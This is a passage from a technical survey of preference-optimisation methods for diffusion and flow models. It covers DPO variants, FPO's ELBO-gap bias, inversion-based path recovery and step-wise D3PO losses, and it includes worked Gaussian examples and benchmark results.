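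They justify the choice with experiments and an analogy to ordinary diffusion training, where dropping the weights also helps. The schedule they discarded was not the ELBO weighting either, since it came from a version of Diffusion-DPO that had already dropped the ELBO weights. For straight-line flows, the ELBO weights a squared velocity error by $(1-t)/t$, which is 9 at $t=0.1$, 1 at $t=0.5$ and about 0.11 at $t=0.9$. Neither a constant nor $(1-t)^2$ matches this. The VeRL-Omni loss uses a constant weight.

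In the same paper, Flow-DPO did better than Flow-RWR, an alternative that needs no ratio. Flow-RWR trains on every video, multiplying each one's velocity error by the exponential of its reward.

### Ranked lists, and losses without a reference model

Preference datasets often contain several images for one prompt. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all $K$ images, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Rafailov and colleagues derive the matching loss for language models in an appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). With the denoising-error estimate in place of the endpoint ratio, the probability of the ranking $x^{(1)}\succ x^{(2)}\succ\dots\succ x^{(K)}$ becomes

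$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp\big(\beta S_\theta(x^{(k)},c)\big)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp\big(\beta S_\theta(x^{(j)},c)\big)}$$

Diffusion-LPO, a 2025 method by Bai and colleagues, trains diffusion models with a Plackett–Luce objective of this kind, which reduces to the pairwise case when there are two images. Because all the images belong to one prompt, $\beta\log Z(c)$ cancels at every stage of the product. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) notes the same cancellation for language models. The negative logarithm of the product is convex in the estimates, so the two uses of Jensen's inequality remain valid.

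For three images, the loss starts at $\log 6$, about 1.79, because all six orders are equally likely when the two models are identical. If training brings the scaled estimates to 1, 0 and $-1$ in the recorded order, the probability of that order is $0.67\times0.73=0.49$ and the loss is 0.72. Diffusion-LPO needs the ratio to the reference model for every image in the list, and a bad estimate for one image affects each choice in which that image is still available. Diffusion-LPO learns only from the order of the images. Wang and colleagues' method, Diffusion LAIR, also uses the sizes of the reward differences.

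MaPO, from *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (2024), removes the reference model:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{MaPO}}=\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L_{\text{simple}}(c,x_0^w;\theta)+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{margin}}(c,x_0^l,x_0^w;\theta)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary denoising loss on the preferred image, and the second separates the preferred image from the rejected one. The method is meant for reference mismatch, where the images in the preference data differ a lot from what the reference model produces, for example because they share a particular style. In such cases, the model should not be constrained to stay close to the reference. But lowering the likelihood of rejected images without any anchor can damage the model, and the denoising term on preferred images serves as that anchor.

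MaPO compares two images under one model, so it needs no endpoint ratio between two models. This saves the memory and evaluations of a second network but gives up a useful correction. Some images are easier to denoise than others under any model. A clear sky, for example, is easier than a crowd. Diffusion-DPO removes most of this difference in difficulty by subtracting the reference model's error on the same noisy image. Comparing raw denoising errors under a single model does not remove it, so a preferred picture of a crowd starts out with a higher error than a rejected picture of the sky.

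## When a difference in denoising error equals the log-likelihood ratio

With the ELBO's timestep weighting, the error of the denoising-error estimate has an exact formula. Write $D_\theta(x_0)$ and $D_{\text{ref}}(x_0)$ for the ELBO gaps of the trained model and the reference model at the output $x_0$, leaving out the prompt. The path ratio averaged over the forward process is then

$$\mathbb E_q[\Lambda]=S_\theta(x_0)=\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)}+D_{\text{ref}}(x_0)-D_\theta(x_0)$$

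The estimate is exact only if the two gaps are equal. Because it is the difference between two lower bounds, it can be above or below the true log-ratio. Suppose the trained model gives an output a log-likelihood of $-100$ with a gap of 3, and the reference model gives it $-102$ with a gap of 0.5. The true log-ratio is $+2$, but the estimate is $-103-(-102.5)=-0.5$.

In the limit of many small steps, a model's gap is zero if its network is the ideal denoiser for the distribution the model generates. Ordinary pretraining moves the network toward this ideal, because it raises the ELBO on the data. A preference loss only widens the difference between two errors, and nothing in it keeps the gap small.

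### A one-dimensional example

The following example is a calculation, not a published result. The "image" is a single number $x$, and $s=\alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. With many small steps, the ELBO weighting turns the denoising-error estimate into an integral over $s$:

$$S_\theta(x)=\frac12\int_0^\infty \mathbb E\big[(x-\hat x_{\text{ref}})^2-(x-\hat x_\theta)^2\big]\,ds$$

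where $\hat x$ is a network's guess at the clean value. The ideal denoiser for data from $\mathcal N(m,1)$ has an average squared error of $\big((x-m)^2+s\big)/(1+s)^2$.

Let the reference model be the ideal denoiser for $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and the trained model the ideal denoiser for $\mathcal N(1,1)$. At $x=2$ the two squared errors differ by $3/(1+s)^2$, and the integral gives the estimate $S=1.5$. This equals the true log-ratio, $-\tfrac12(2-1)^2+\tfrac12\cdot 2^2=1.5$.

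Now suppose training has changed the network only at high noise. It predicts as if the data followed $\mathcal N(1,1)$ where $s<1$, and still predicts as if they followed $\mathcal N(0,1)$ where $s>1$. The integrand is then nonzero only for $s$ between 0 and 1, which halves the estimate to 0.75.

What this network generates depends on the sampler. Both samplers arrive at $s=1$ with the distribution $\mathcal N(0.707,1)$, since a data mean of 1 has shrunk by the factor $\alpha_t=1/\sqrt2$. From there on the network behaves like the reference model:

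- The SDE sampler draws the clean value from $\mathcal N(x_t/\sqrt2,\;\tfrac12)$, which pulls the mean down again. The outputs follow $\mathcal N(0.5,1)$.
- The ODE sampler leaves each point where it is, because a standard normal distribution stays standard normal at every noise level and has no velocity. The outputs follow $\mathcal N(0.707,1)$.

| Output | Estimate | True log-ratio, SDE | True log-ratio, ODE |
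|---|---|---|---|
| $x=2$ | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1.164 |
| $x=0.4$ | $-0.05$ | $+0.075$ | $+0.033$ |
| Difference between the two | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.131 |

At $x=0.4$ even the sign is wrong: the trained model makes this output more likely under either sampler, and the estimate is negative.

The SDE column agrees with the identity. The reference model has no gap, and the trained model has a gap of 0.125 at both outputs. DPO subtracts one output's gap from the other's, so the gaps cancel and the estimated margin is correct for the SDE sampler. PPO doesn't subtract them, so the same gap would multiply every likelihood ratio by 0.88. The constant gap is specific to a pure shift. If the network instead predicted as for $\mathcal N(0,2)$ at high noise, the gap would be 0.008 at $x=0$ and 0.074 at $x=2$, and it would no longer cancel.

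For the ODE sampler, the error differs between the two outputs even for a pure shift, and the estimated margin is about 29% too small. The ELBO bounds only the SDE sampler's likelihood. At $x=-1$ the estimate is $-0.75$ and the ODE log-ratio is $-0.957$, so the trained model's ELBO is 0.207 above its log-likelihood under the ODE. The two samplers agree when the network is the ideal denoiser for a single distribution, as in the first version of the example. Many image and video models use a deterministic sampler, so preference training should often be estimating the ODE ratio.

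### An exact decomposition for flow matching

Han, Sun and Lin (2026), in *When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?*, take the ODE likelihood as the target and derive what separates it from the velocity error on one output. For straight-line paths $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, and any positive weighting $w(t)$, they prove

$$-\log p_\theta(x_0)=H_\eta+J_w(\theta;x_0)+G_w(\theta;x_0)+B_\eta(\theta;x_0)$$

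- $H_\eta=\frac d2\log(2\pi e\,\eta^2)$ is the entropy of the output after a small amount of noising, up to time $\eta$. It is the same for every model.
- $J_w=\int_\eta^1 w(t)\,\mathbb E\|\Delta v\|^2dt$ is the weighted velocity error, with $\Delta v$ the predicted velocity minus the known velocity $(x_t-x_0)/t$.
- $G_w=\int_\eta^1\mathbb E\langle\Delta v,\;\Delta s-w(t)\Delta v\rangle\,dt$ is the interior residual. $\Delta s$ is the score of the noised output minus the score of the model's own distribution at time $t$.
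- $B_\eta$ is the boundary residual, the error from stopping at time $\eta$ instead of 0. It vanishes as $\eta$ goes to 0.

The proof follows the KL divergence between the noised versions of $x_0$ and the distribution that the model's ODE produces at the same time. At $t=1$ both are pure noise and the divergence is zero. Moving back towards the data, it changes at a rate set by the product of the velocity mismatch and the score mismatch. Adding up these changes gives

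$$\mathbb E\big[-\log p_\eta^\theta(x_\eta)\big]=H_\eta+\int_\eta^1\mathbb E\langle\Delta v,\Delta s\rangle\,dt$$

The log-likelihood depends on a velocity error multiplied by a score error, while the training loss contains the squared velocity error. The two coincide if $\Delta s=w(t)\Delta v$.

For a network perfectly trained on a fixed dataset, this condition holds with $w(t)=(1-t)/t$. If $m$ is the average clean output given $x_t$, then $\Delta v=(x_0-m)/t$ and $\Delta s=(1-t)(x_0-m)/t^2$, so the interior residual is zero. Han, Sun and Lin call this weighting score-calibrated. It is the ELBO weighting for straight-line flows.

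With the unweighted velocity error ($w=1$), even a perfect network gives the wrong log-likelihood ratio. In the Gaussian example with the full shift, the unweighted difference at $x=2$ is 2.36 instead of 1.5 (again a calculation). The difference is $\pi/2$ times the true log-ratio at every $x$, so a smaller $\beta$ would correct for it, but for other distributions the factor need not be constant.

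During training, the score-calibrated weighting fails as well. Han, Sun and Lin give the case of a network that predicts zero velocity everywhere. Its ODE turns standard normal noise into standard normal data, so its output distribution may be exactly right. At $x_0=0$, the interior residual is nevertheless $(1-\eta)^2/2$, close to one half. Their findings on when the velocity error can replace a likelihood or a likelihood ratio come down to one exact case:

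| Situation | Plain velocity error | Score-calibrated error |
|---|---|---|
| Training towards a fixed dataset, not finished | Not exact | Not exact |
| Training towards a fixed dataset, perfect optimum | Not exact | Exact up to the boundary residual |
| Reinforcement learning with the estimated ratio, during training | Biased, but useful in some tests | Biased, but useful in some tests |
| Reinforcement learning with the estimated ratio, after optimisation | No guarantee | No guarantee |

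A difference in denoising error equals the log-likelihood ratio only if the network minimises the denoising error on the data. A DPO run does not meet this condition, even though its dataset is fixed, because DPO raises the error on the rejected outputs.

The exact case survives a numerical test. Han, Sun and Lin trained small flow models on distributions whose likelihood they could compute. They compared the true negative log-likelihood with $H_\eta+J_w$ and report the mean absolute error:

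| Data | Plain | Score-calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, three Gaussians | 0.800 | 0.223 |
| Two dimensions, average of a Gaussian mixture and a banana shape | 1.294 | 0.377 |
| 32 dimensions, eight Gaussians | 19.402 | 3.012 |

The weighting used to compute the estimate mattered, but the weighting used in training made almost no difference, as theory predicts for a network near its optimum. Part of the remaining error is numerical, since adding the estimated residuals still left errors of about 0.2 in one dimension and 2.3 to 2.6 in 32 dimensions.

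Score calibration did worse than the plain error on one dataset, two thin interlocking arcs, where it gave 0.895 and the plain error gave 0.580. The experiments stop at $\eta=0.1$, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the arcs are only 0.07 wide. Smoothing at that scale blurs the arcs and makes the boundary residual large.

### FPO, and the reward that a biased ratio optimises

McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Flow Matching Policy Gradients*, use this kind of estimate inside PPO. Their method, flow policy optimisation (FPO), trains controllers for simulated robots, so the output is an action and the observation takes the place of the prompt. The controller generates an action with any sampler. FPO then adds noise to the action at a few random noise levels and records the velocity error of the old policy. After each update, it computes the error of the new policy with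 the same noises, and the estimated likelihood ratio is

$$\hat\rho(\theta)=\exp\big(L_{\text{old}}(x_0)-L_\theta(x_0)\big)$$

where $L$ is the average error. This number goes into the clipped PPO objective in place of $\rho$. With few noise draws it also carries random error, apart from the bias that would remain with infinitely many.

The justification runs through the ELBO. For a suitable weighting, $L$ is the negative ELBO plus a constant, so $\hat\rho$ is a ratio of exponentiated ELBOs:

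$$\hat\rho=\frac{p_\theta(x_0)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_0)}\,\exp\big(D_{\text{old}}(x_0)-D_\theta(x_0)\big)$$

McAllister and colleagues argue that the extra factor helps because maximising $\hat\rho$ both raises the likelihood and shrinks the gap, so the ELBO approximates the likelihood more closely.

The result of Han, Sun and Lin on the exact bias, their Proposition 6.1, does not need the ELBO weighting and refers to the ODE likelihood. Subtracting their decomposition for the old policy from that for the new one removes the entropy and leaves

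$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_0)}=\big[J_w(\theta_{\text{old}};x_0)-J_w(\theta;x_0)\big]-\delta(x_0),\qquad \delta=\Delta G_w+\Delta B_\eta$$

where $\Delta$ stands for new policy minus old policy. The bracket is FPO's estimate. Without clipping, training on the estimated ratio therefore maximises

$$\mathbb E_{x_0\sim p_{\text{old}}}\big[\hat\rho(x_0)\,R(x_0)\big]=\mathbb E_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\big[R(x_0)\,e^{\delta(x_0)}\big]$$

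Han, Sun and Lin call $R\,e^{\delta}$ the gap-tilted reward. An output with $\delta=0.7$ counts as if its reward were twice as high. In the Gaussian example, with the reference model as the old policy and the ODE as sampler, the reward at $x=2$ would count at 66% of its value and the reward at $x=0.4$ at 92%. The model can raise the tilted objective by producing better outputs or by changing $\delta$. If every output had a reward of 1, changing $\delta$ could still raise the tilted objective, even though the true objective could not improve.

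This doesn't refute the argument for FPO, because when an output has a positive advantage, any part of the gain that goes into tightening the bound does no harm to later estimates. But *DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao et al., 2026) points out that the log-likelihood can fall while the ELBO rises, if the gap between them shrinks by more than the log-likelihood drops. For example, if the log-likelihood falls by 0.1 and the gap shrinks by 0.3, the ELBO rises by 0.2.

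### Negative advantages

The case for FPO considers only actions that the update should favour, but about half the samples in a typical GRPO group have negative advantages. PPO lowers the ratio for these samples by lowering the ELBO. The ELBO can fall because the likelihood falls or because the gap between it and the log-likelihood widens, and the objective does not distinguish between the two.

Han, Sun and Lin construct an example in which the update changes the estimated log-ratio but not the true one. The data follow a round two-dimensional Gaussian, and the old policy is the perfect flow for it. The new policy adds a swirl of strength $a$ around the centre to the velocity. Rotating a round Gaussian leaves it unchanged, so both policies generate the same distribution, including under SDE sampling, and the true log-ratio is zero everywhere. But the velocity error at the centre grows with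 the swirl, and the estimated log-ratio there is about $-a^2/3$ when $\eta$ is small, even with score-calibrated weighting.

Suppose the output at the centre has advantage $-r$, and a penalty $\lambda a^2$ discourages the swirl. The objective is then

$$-r\,e^{-a^2/3}-\lambda a^2$$

If $\lambda<r/3$, the maximum lies at a non-zero swirl. With $r=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the optimum is $a\approx1.9$, where the estimated ratio is 0.3. The probability of the bad output does not change, although the estimate implies that it has fallen by 70%. Clipping would end the update once the estimated ratio fell to 0.8, but the next batch uses the swirling model as its old policy, so the ratio starts again at one.

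The appendix to *GenPO++* (2026), a paper on a competing method, gives the general form. The gradient of FPO's unclipped objective is

$$A\,\hat\rho\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_0)-\nabla_\theta D_\theta(x_0)\big]$$

and an update along the gap term alone can leave the likelihood locally unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether this happens in training, and not only in constructed examples, using a diffusion language model small enough to compute everything. The model writes two tokens, each A or B, by filling in two blanks in random order. The gap grew substantially during FPO training. They also tested SPG (sandwiched policy gradient), a 2025 method that uses the ELBO for positive advantages and an upper bound on the log-likelihood for negative ones. This is a sensible fix, since the likelihood must fall if an upper bound on it falls far enough. The gap grew less than with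 FPO but was still considerable. The upper bound is itself intractable, so SPG has to approximate it, and Jiang and colleagues add that a valid bound on the objective does not guarantee that its gradient points in the right direction.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (*ReFPO*, 2026) found that drops in FPO's reward coincided with spikes in its estimated ratio on three simulated robot control tasks. They attribute the instability to negative advantages, which reverse the usual training gradient and distort the flow. That fits the gap account, although they did not measure the gap.

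There is a good argument that FPO starts out well. A gap cannot be negative, so wherever it is zero its gradient is zero too, and the ELBO has the same gradient as the log-likelihood. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the first updates from a well-trained model follow the true policy gradient, and that the trouble comes later as the gap opens. The Gaussian example supports this for the SDE sampler. Shifting the high-noise predictions by a small $m$ instead of 1 gives

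| Quantity | Value at output $x$ |
|---|---|
| Estimate | $mx/2-m^2/4$ |
| True log-ratio, SDE | $mx/2-m^2/8$ |
| True log-ratio, ODE | $mx/\sqrt2-m^2/4$ |

For small $m$, the estimate and the SDE ratio agree. The ODE ratio differs from both by a factor of about 1.4, however small the shift, so the argument doesn't apply to deterministic sampling. McAllister and colleagues consider it an advantage that FPO works with any sampler, but one estimate cannot match the likelihoods of several samplers when those likelihoods differ. *OGPO* (2026), which describes a method that compares individual denoising steps, also objects that FPO's ratio has a weaker connection to the random denoising process that generated the actions.

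### Keeping the gap small

The remedy in *DiPOD* is to keep training the model on its own outputs. Ideally, each policy update would follow a round of ordinary denoising training on samples from the current model, which closes the gap without changing what the model generates. Since this is slow, the practical version adds a small multiple of the ELBO gradient to every update:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\text{step}\times\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[A_i\,\nabla_\theta\text{ELBO}_\theta(x_i)+0.05\,\nabla_\theta\text{ELBO}_\theta(x_i)\Big]$$

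Apart from clipping, this is the same as adding 0.05 to every advantage. An advantage of $-1.34$ becomes $-1.29$, so the update still lowers the ELBO of bad outputs almost as strongly. The extra term probably works through the part of the gradient that the samples share. Advantages within a group average to zero, so their effects on this part cancel, while the added 0.05 always pushes it in the same direction.

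Jiang and colleagues applied both algorithms to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters. The scores are percentages:

| Method | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 (harder mathematics) | Countdown (arithmetic puzzle) | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | 81.50 | 36.60 | 12.50 | 6.88 |
| FPO with the extra term | 83.24 | 37.00 | 75.39 | 25.78 |
| SPG | 84.23 | 37.80 | 51.95 | 25.12 |
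| SPG with the extra term | 84.91 | 40.00 | 80.08 | 97.56 |

The gains are very large on the two puzzles and small on mathematics. Jiang and colleagues warn that results can vary a lot between random seeds, and they used the seeds from the SPG code. They measured the gap only in the two-token model, so the benchmark scores support the explanation indirectly.

*ReFPO* uses nearly the same formula for a different reason. It adds the unweighted flow-matching loss to the objective, with a coefficient of 0.04, to straighten the paths. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) introduces FPO++, which keeps PPO's clipping only for positive advantages. For negative advantages, it uses an objective that pulls the ratio back once it leaves the permitted band, whereas PPO only sets the gradient to zero. This is meant to prevent large increases in the flow-matching loss and so keep the gap stable.

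### Why a wrong ratio can still train a model

Han, Sun and Lin also ran reinforcement learning with the estimated ratio in a setting where they could check it against the true one. They started from their pretrained flow models and rewarded outputs near a chosen point, with a maximum reward of 1. The table covers the runs that used the plain velocity error and reports the mean absolute error of the log-ratio at the end of training.

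| Data | Final reward | Error relative to the starting model | Error relative to the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 0.995 | 7.9 | 0.47 |
| Two dimensions, Gaussian mixture | 0.981 | 1.57 | 0.05 |
| 4 dimensions | 0.997 | 9.5 | 0.82 |
| 16 dimensions | 0.991 | 18.3 | 1.57 |
| 32 dimensions | 0.910 | 1,383 | 2.6 |

When rewards were nearly maximal, the log-ratios were off by several units. The figure of 1,383 may be a poor measure of the true bias, because the numerical estimates of the residuals broke down in the same run and reached roughly a billion. But the other rows show the same pattern. The error relative to the old policy is much smaller, as expected, because that estimate is exact at the start of every round, while the estimate relative to a frozen reference model is not reset in this way.

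Even the smaller errors are often too large for the ratio to work as an importance weight. An error of 0.47 is more than twice as far as PPO's clipping usually lets the ratio move in either direction. Training still succeeded, possibly because the clipping was much tighter than usual. The ratio could move by only 0.00001 in the one- and two-dimensional runs, and by 0.05 in the higher-dimensional ones. With limits this tight, each sample stops contributing to the update once its denoising error has moved slightly in the direction its advantage favors. The update therefore depends on the direction of the change in denoising error and hardly at all on its size. These runs are evidence that advantage-weighted denoising errors can improve a reward, but only weak evidence for the ratio as an estimate of probability.

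Han, Sun and Lin varied how quickly the old policy follows the trained model and counted a run as successful if its final reward reached 0.9. In one and two dimensions, only runs that replaced the old policy every round succeeded at the default clipping width. From 4 to 32 dimensions, 7 of 8 runs that updated the old policy with a moving average succeeded, compared with 4 of 8 that replaced it every round. Every run in this test that kept the starting model as the comparison failed. Errors in the ratio may not be the cause, because clipping around a frozen model would stop even an exact ratio from moving far. In a further test that varied the clipping, all seven successful runs with a frozen comparison had clipping switched off. Each result comes from a single random seed.

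The same pattern appeared with flow models for the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the reward was a classifier's probability that an image belonged to a chosen class. Replacing the old policy every round brought the reward to 1.000 on both. Han, Sun and Lin judged that computing the exact likelihood at this size required too much computation and was too inaccurate, so the image runs don't show how far the estimated ratio was from the true one.

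Some researchers now use FPO without claiming that it gives a likelihood ratio. Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, describe it as a surrogate for policy change and use it to train the part of a large pretrained model that controls a robot arm. They chose it because their sampler, a fast multistep ODE solver, has no step-by-step likelihoods to compare. The average success rate on four physical tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%.

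## Recovering the path: inversion and step-by-step comparison

Diffusion-DPO needs the paths by which the trained model would have generated an image, but it uses randomly noised copies of the image instead. With an SDE sampler, an ideal denoiser's paths look like these noised copies, so a mismatch appears only as training moves the network away from that ideal. With an ODE sampler, the mismatch exists from the start, because random noising almost never produces the single path that leads to the image.

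Some methods recover the path by running the sampler backwards. Others compare the intermediate states of images the model has just generated. SDPO keeps the noised copies and weights them by how well they agree with the model.

### DDIM inversion

DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), which Song, Meng and Ermon introduced in 2020, is a widely used deterministic sampler. Each step estimates the clean image and then puts the predicted noise back at the next lower level:

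$$\frac{x_{t-1}}{\alpha_{t-1}}=\frac{x_t}{\alpha_t}-\Big(\frac{\sigma_t}{\alpha_t}-\frac{\sigma_{t-1}}{\alpha_{t-1}}\Big)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

Solving this for $x_t$ requires the network's prediction at $x_t$, which is the unknown. DDIM inversion uses the prediction at the less noisy neighbour:

$$\frac{x_t}{\alpha_t}=\frac{x_{t-1}}{\alpha_{t-1}}+\Big(\frac{\sigma_t}{\alpha_t}-\frac{\sigma_{t-1}}{\alpha_{t-1}}\Big)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_{t-1},t-1)$$

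Starting from the finished image and repeating this step gives the whole path back to the initial noise. Neighbouring predictions are nearly equal when the steps are small, but with large steps the errors add up. In the one-dimensional example with data from $\mathcal N(0,1)$, the exact path to the output $x=2$ equals 2 at every noise level. In a calculation with steps spaced evenly in $\arcsin\sigma_t$, inversion ends at 1.77 with 10 steps, 1.88 with 20 and 1.97 with 80. Forward noising would end at a random draw from $\mathcal N(0,1)$ that is independent of the output.

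### Inversion-DPO: two squared differences instead of four errors

In their paper on Inversion-DPO, Li and colleagues put the inverted path into the path ratio. They treat each denoising step as a Gaussian with a small variance $s_t^2$. On the trained model's own path, $x_{t-1}$ lies at the trained model's mean, so the log transition ratio is $\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2/(2s_t^2)$. Adding up the steps and dropping the factors gives

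$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^w,t)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w,t)\|^2-\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^l,t)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l,t)\|^2\Big]\Big)$$

This formula replaces the four denoising errors of Diffusion-DPO with two squared differences between the networks, and it no longer contains the added noise. Li and colleagues claim that this ratio has no approximation error. However, a deterministic sampler has $s_t=0$, which makes the transition ratio infinite, so dropping the factor does more than simplify the formula.

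The formula also cannot recover the sign of the endpoint log-ratio. A squared difference is never negative, but any trained model that differs from its reference must make some outputs less likely, and the log-ratio is negative for those outputs. Suppose the reference model is again the ideal denoiser for $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and the trained model is the ideal denoiser for $\mathcal N(1,1)$. The true log-ratio is $x-\tfrac12$, which is $1.5$ at $x=2$ and $-1.5$ at $x=-1$. The two noise predictions differ by $\alpha_t\sigma_t$ whatever the output is, so Inversion-DPO gives every output the same value and the margin between any two outputs is zero.

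The implementation adds another discrepancy because it obtains the path by inverting with the reference model. On that path, $x_{t-1}$ lies at the reference model's mean, and the same algebra gives the log-ratio a minus sign. This agrees with the diagram of the training pipeline, which shows the network matching the predictions on the preferred image and moving away from them on the rejected one, but the printed loss does the opposite. With either sign, the gradient at the start of training would be exactly zero, because the two networks are identical and the gradient of a squared difference is zero when the difference is zero. Training evidently does progress, so the code probably compares the network with a slightly different target, such as the noise recorded during inversion.

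Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL for 2,000 steps on 851,293 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2. These are the SDXL results according to two automatic judges:

| Training | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.223 | 6.07 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.227 | 6.05 |
| Inversion-DPO, one random step of the path | 0.228 | 6.11 |
| Inversion-DPO, whole path, 20 steps | 0.228 | 6.08 |
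| Inversion-DPO, whole path, 40 steps | 0.229 | 6.13 |
| Inversion-DPO, whole path, 80 steps | 0.232 | 6.24 |

The version with one random step comes closest to testing the path by itself, though it also changes the loss. Its PickScore is only 0.001 above that of Diffusion-DPO. The clear gain requires 80 inversion steps, which make the path more accurate but also give each update 80 terms of the sum instead of one. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two methods tie at 0.212.

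Ten participants judged which image matched the prompt better and chose Inversion-DPO over Diffusion-DPO in 73% of comparisons. They chose it over base SDXL in only 67%, which is odd if Diffusion-DPO improves on SDXL.

Li and colleagues also report training more than twice as fast, but they measure speed in training steps. Each step of Inversion-DPO includes inverting both images, which they acknowledge adds computation. Their own rerun of Diffusion-DPO, on two GPUs, reached a PickScore of 0.2245, below the released model's 0.227.

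### InPO: chosen noise instead of random noise

It is possible to use inversion and keep all four denoising errors. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InPO*, treat the network at each noise level as a generator that produces the clean image in a single step. They look for a noisy state that the network would turn back into $x_0$ in that step, which means finding a noise $\delta$ with

$$\delta=\epsilon_\theta(\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\delta,\;t)$$

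Solving the equation directly is slow, so ten steps of DDIM inversion approximate the state $x_t$ instead. The loss is the Diffusion-DPO loss with the random noise replaced by $\tau_t=(x_t-\alpha_t x_0)/\sigma_t$, the noise that leads from the image to the inverted state. This loss keeps the information that Inversion-DPO discards. In the Gaussian example, the difference in denoising error grows with $x$, as the true log-ratio does.

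Some approximations remain. Lu and colleagues invert without the prompt, because guidance, the usual technique of exaggerating the prompt's influence, causes large numerical errors in inversion. The model generates with a prompt and strong guidance, so the recovered path is not the one it would follow. They also simplify the ratio for the image and its noisy state together, which has two parts:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0,x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0,x_t)}=\log\frac{p_\theta(x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_t)}+\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid x_t)}$$

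InPO sets the first part to zero, which is nearly right at high noise. At low noise, however, $x_t$ is almost the image itself, so the omitted part contains almost the whole endpoint ratio.

On SDXL, InPO's images scored higher than Diffusion-DPO's in 59% of comparisons by PickScore and 66% by HPS, both models of human preference. By CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, they scored higher in only 47%. The headline results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 start from a model already fine-tuned on the preferred images, so a run without that initial fine-tuning gives a fairer comparison. In that run, InPO's median PickScore (times 100) on 3,200 prompts was 21.76, compared with 21.27 for Diffusion-DPO and 20.72 for the base model. Training took 57.6 GPU-hours, against 204.8 for Diffusion-DPO.

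Inversion accuracy had a smaller effect. With the fine-tuned starting model, the score rose from 21.83 with three inversion steps to 21.89 with ten and 21.96 with thirty. Three steps did nearly as well as thirty, which suggests that the benefit did not come mainly from an accurate path.

SmPO-Diffusion, a 2025 method from the same group, replaces the binary preference label with a smoothed one. According to Li and colleagues, it also adds a renoising step after several steps of inversion.

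The images in Pick-a-Pic come from generators other than the model being trained, so even a perfect inversion may recover a path that this model would hardly ever take.

### Comparing steps of generated images

D3PO, which Yang, Tao and colleagues released in 2023, generates both images during training and stores every intermediate state. The paths are then the model's own, and each transition ratio is an exact calculation with two Gaussians. The loss applies the DPO formula to one step at a time:

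$$\mathcal L_{\text{D3PO}}=-\,\mathbb E\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^w\mid x_t^w,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}^w\mid x_t^w,c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^l\mid x_t^l,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}^l\mid x_t^l,c)}\right)$$

*Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, ICCV 2025) points out that D3PO assumes the preference between two finished images also holds between their noisy states at every step. Another possible justification for the loss is that the average of the single-step losses, with $\beta T$ in place of $\beta$, is an upper bound on the loss for whole paths. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which Diffusion-DPO also uses for its random timestep. But minimising this bound still makes every step of the preferred path more likely, including steps that made the image worse.

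The difficulty becomes clear when one solves the KL-penalised problem for a single step. If $R(x_{t-1})$ is the reward for where the step leads, the solution satisfies

$$R(x_{t-1})=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}+\beta\log Z(x_t,c)$$

The normaliser depends on the state as well as the prompt. Two candidates drawn from the same $x_t$ share it, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. When the steps start from different states, the term $\beta\log Z(x_t^w,c)-\beta\log Z(x_t^l,c)$ remains. This is the difference between the states' soft values, which measure how promising each state already was.

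For example, let $\beta=1$ and suppose the reference model chooses between two next steps with equal probability. From state A the steps lead to rewards of 5 and 6, and from state B to rewards of 1 and 2. One path takes the worse step from A and the other takes the better step from B. The first path wins the comparison, with a reward of 5 against 2. But relative to the reference, the optimal model makes the worse step from A less likely, with a log-ratio of $-0.62$, and the better step from B more likely, with a log-ratio of $+0.38$. The correct margin between the steps is therefore $-1$, while the difference in value between the states is $+4$. D3PO leaves out the $+4$ and pushes the margin towards $+3$, which favours the wrong step in both states. Over many pairs the better step from each state still wins more often, so the training signal is noisy but still carries some information.

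Ren and colleagues, who introduced TailorPO in 2025, add an argument about the direction of the gradient. It follows from the Gaussian formula. When both candidates come from the same $x_t$, the difference of their log transition ratios is

$$\frac{1}{s_t^2}\big\langle x_{t-1}^w-x_{t-1}^l,\;\mu_\theta(x_t)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\big\rangle$$

The loss therefore pulls the predicted mean in the direction from the rejected candidate to the preferred one. When the two states differ, the gradient has two parts, one pulling the mean towards the step taken from $x_t^w$ and the other pushing it away from the step taken from $x_t^l$. Both act on the same network weights, so they can interfere.

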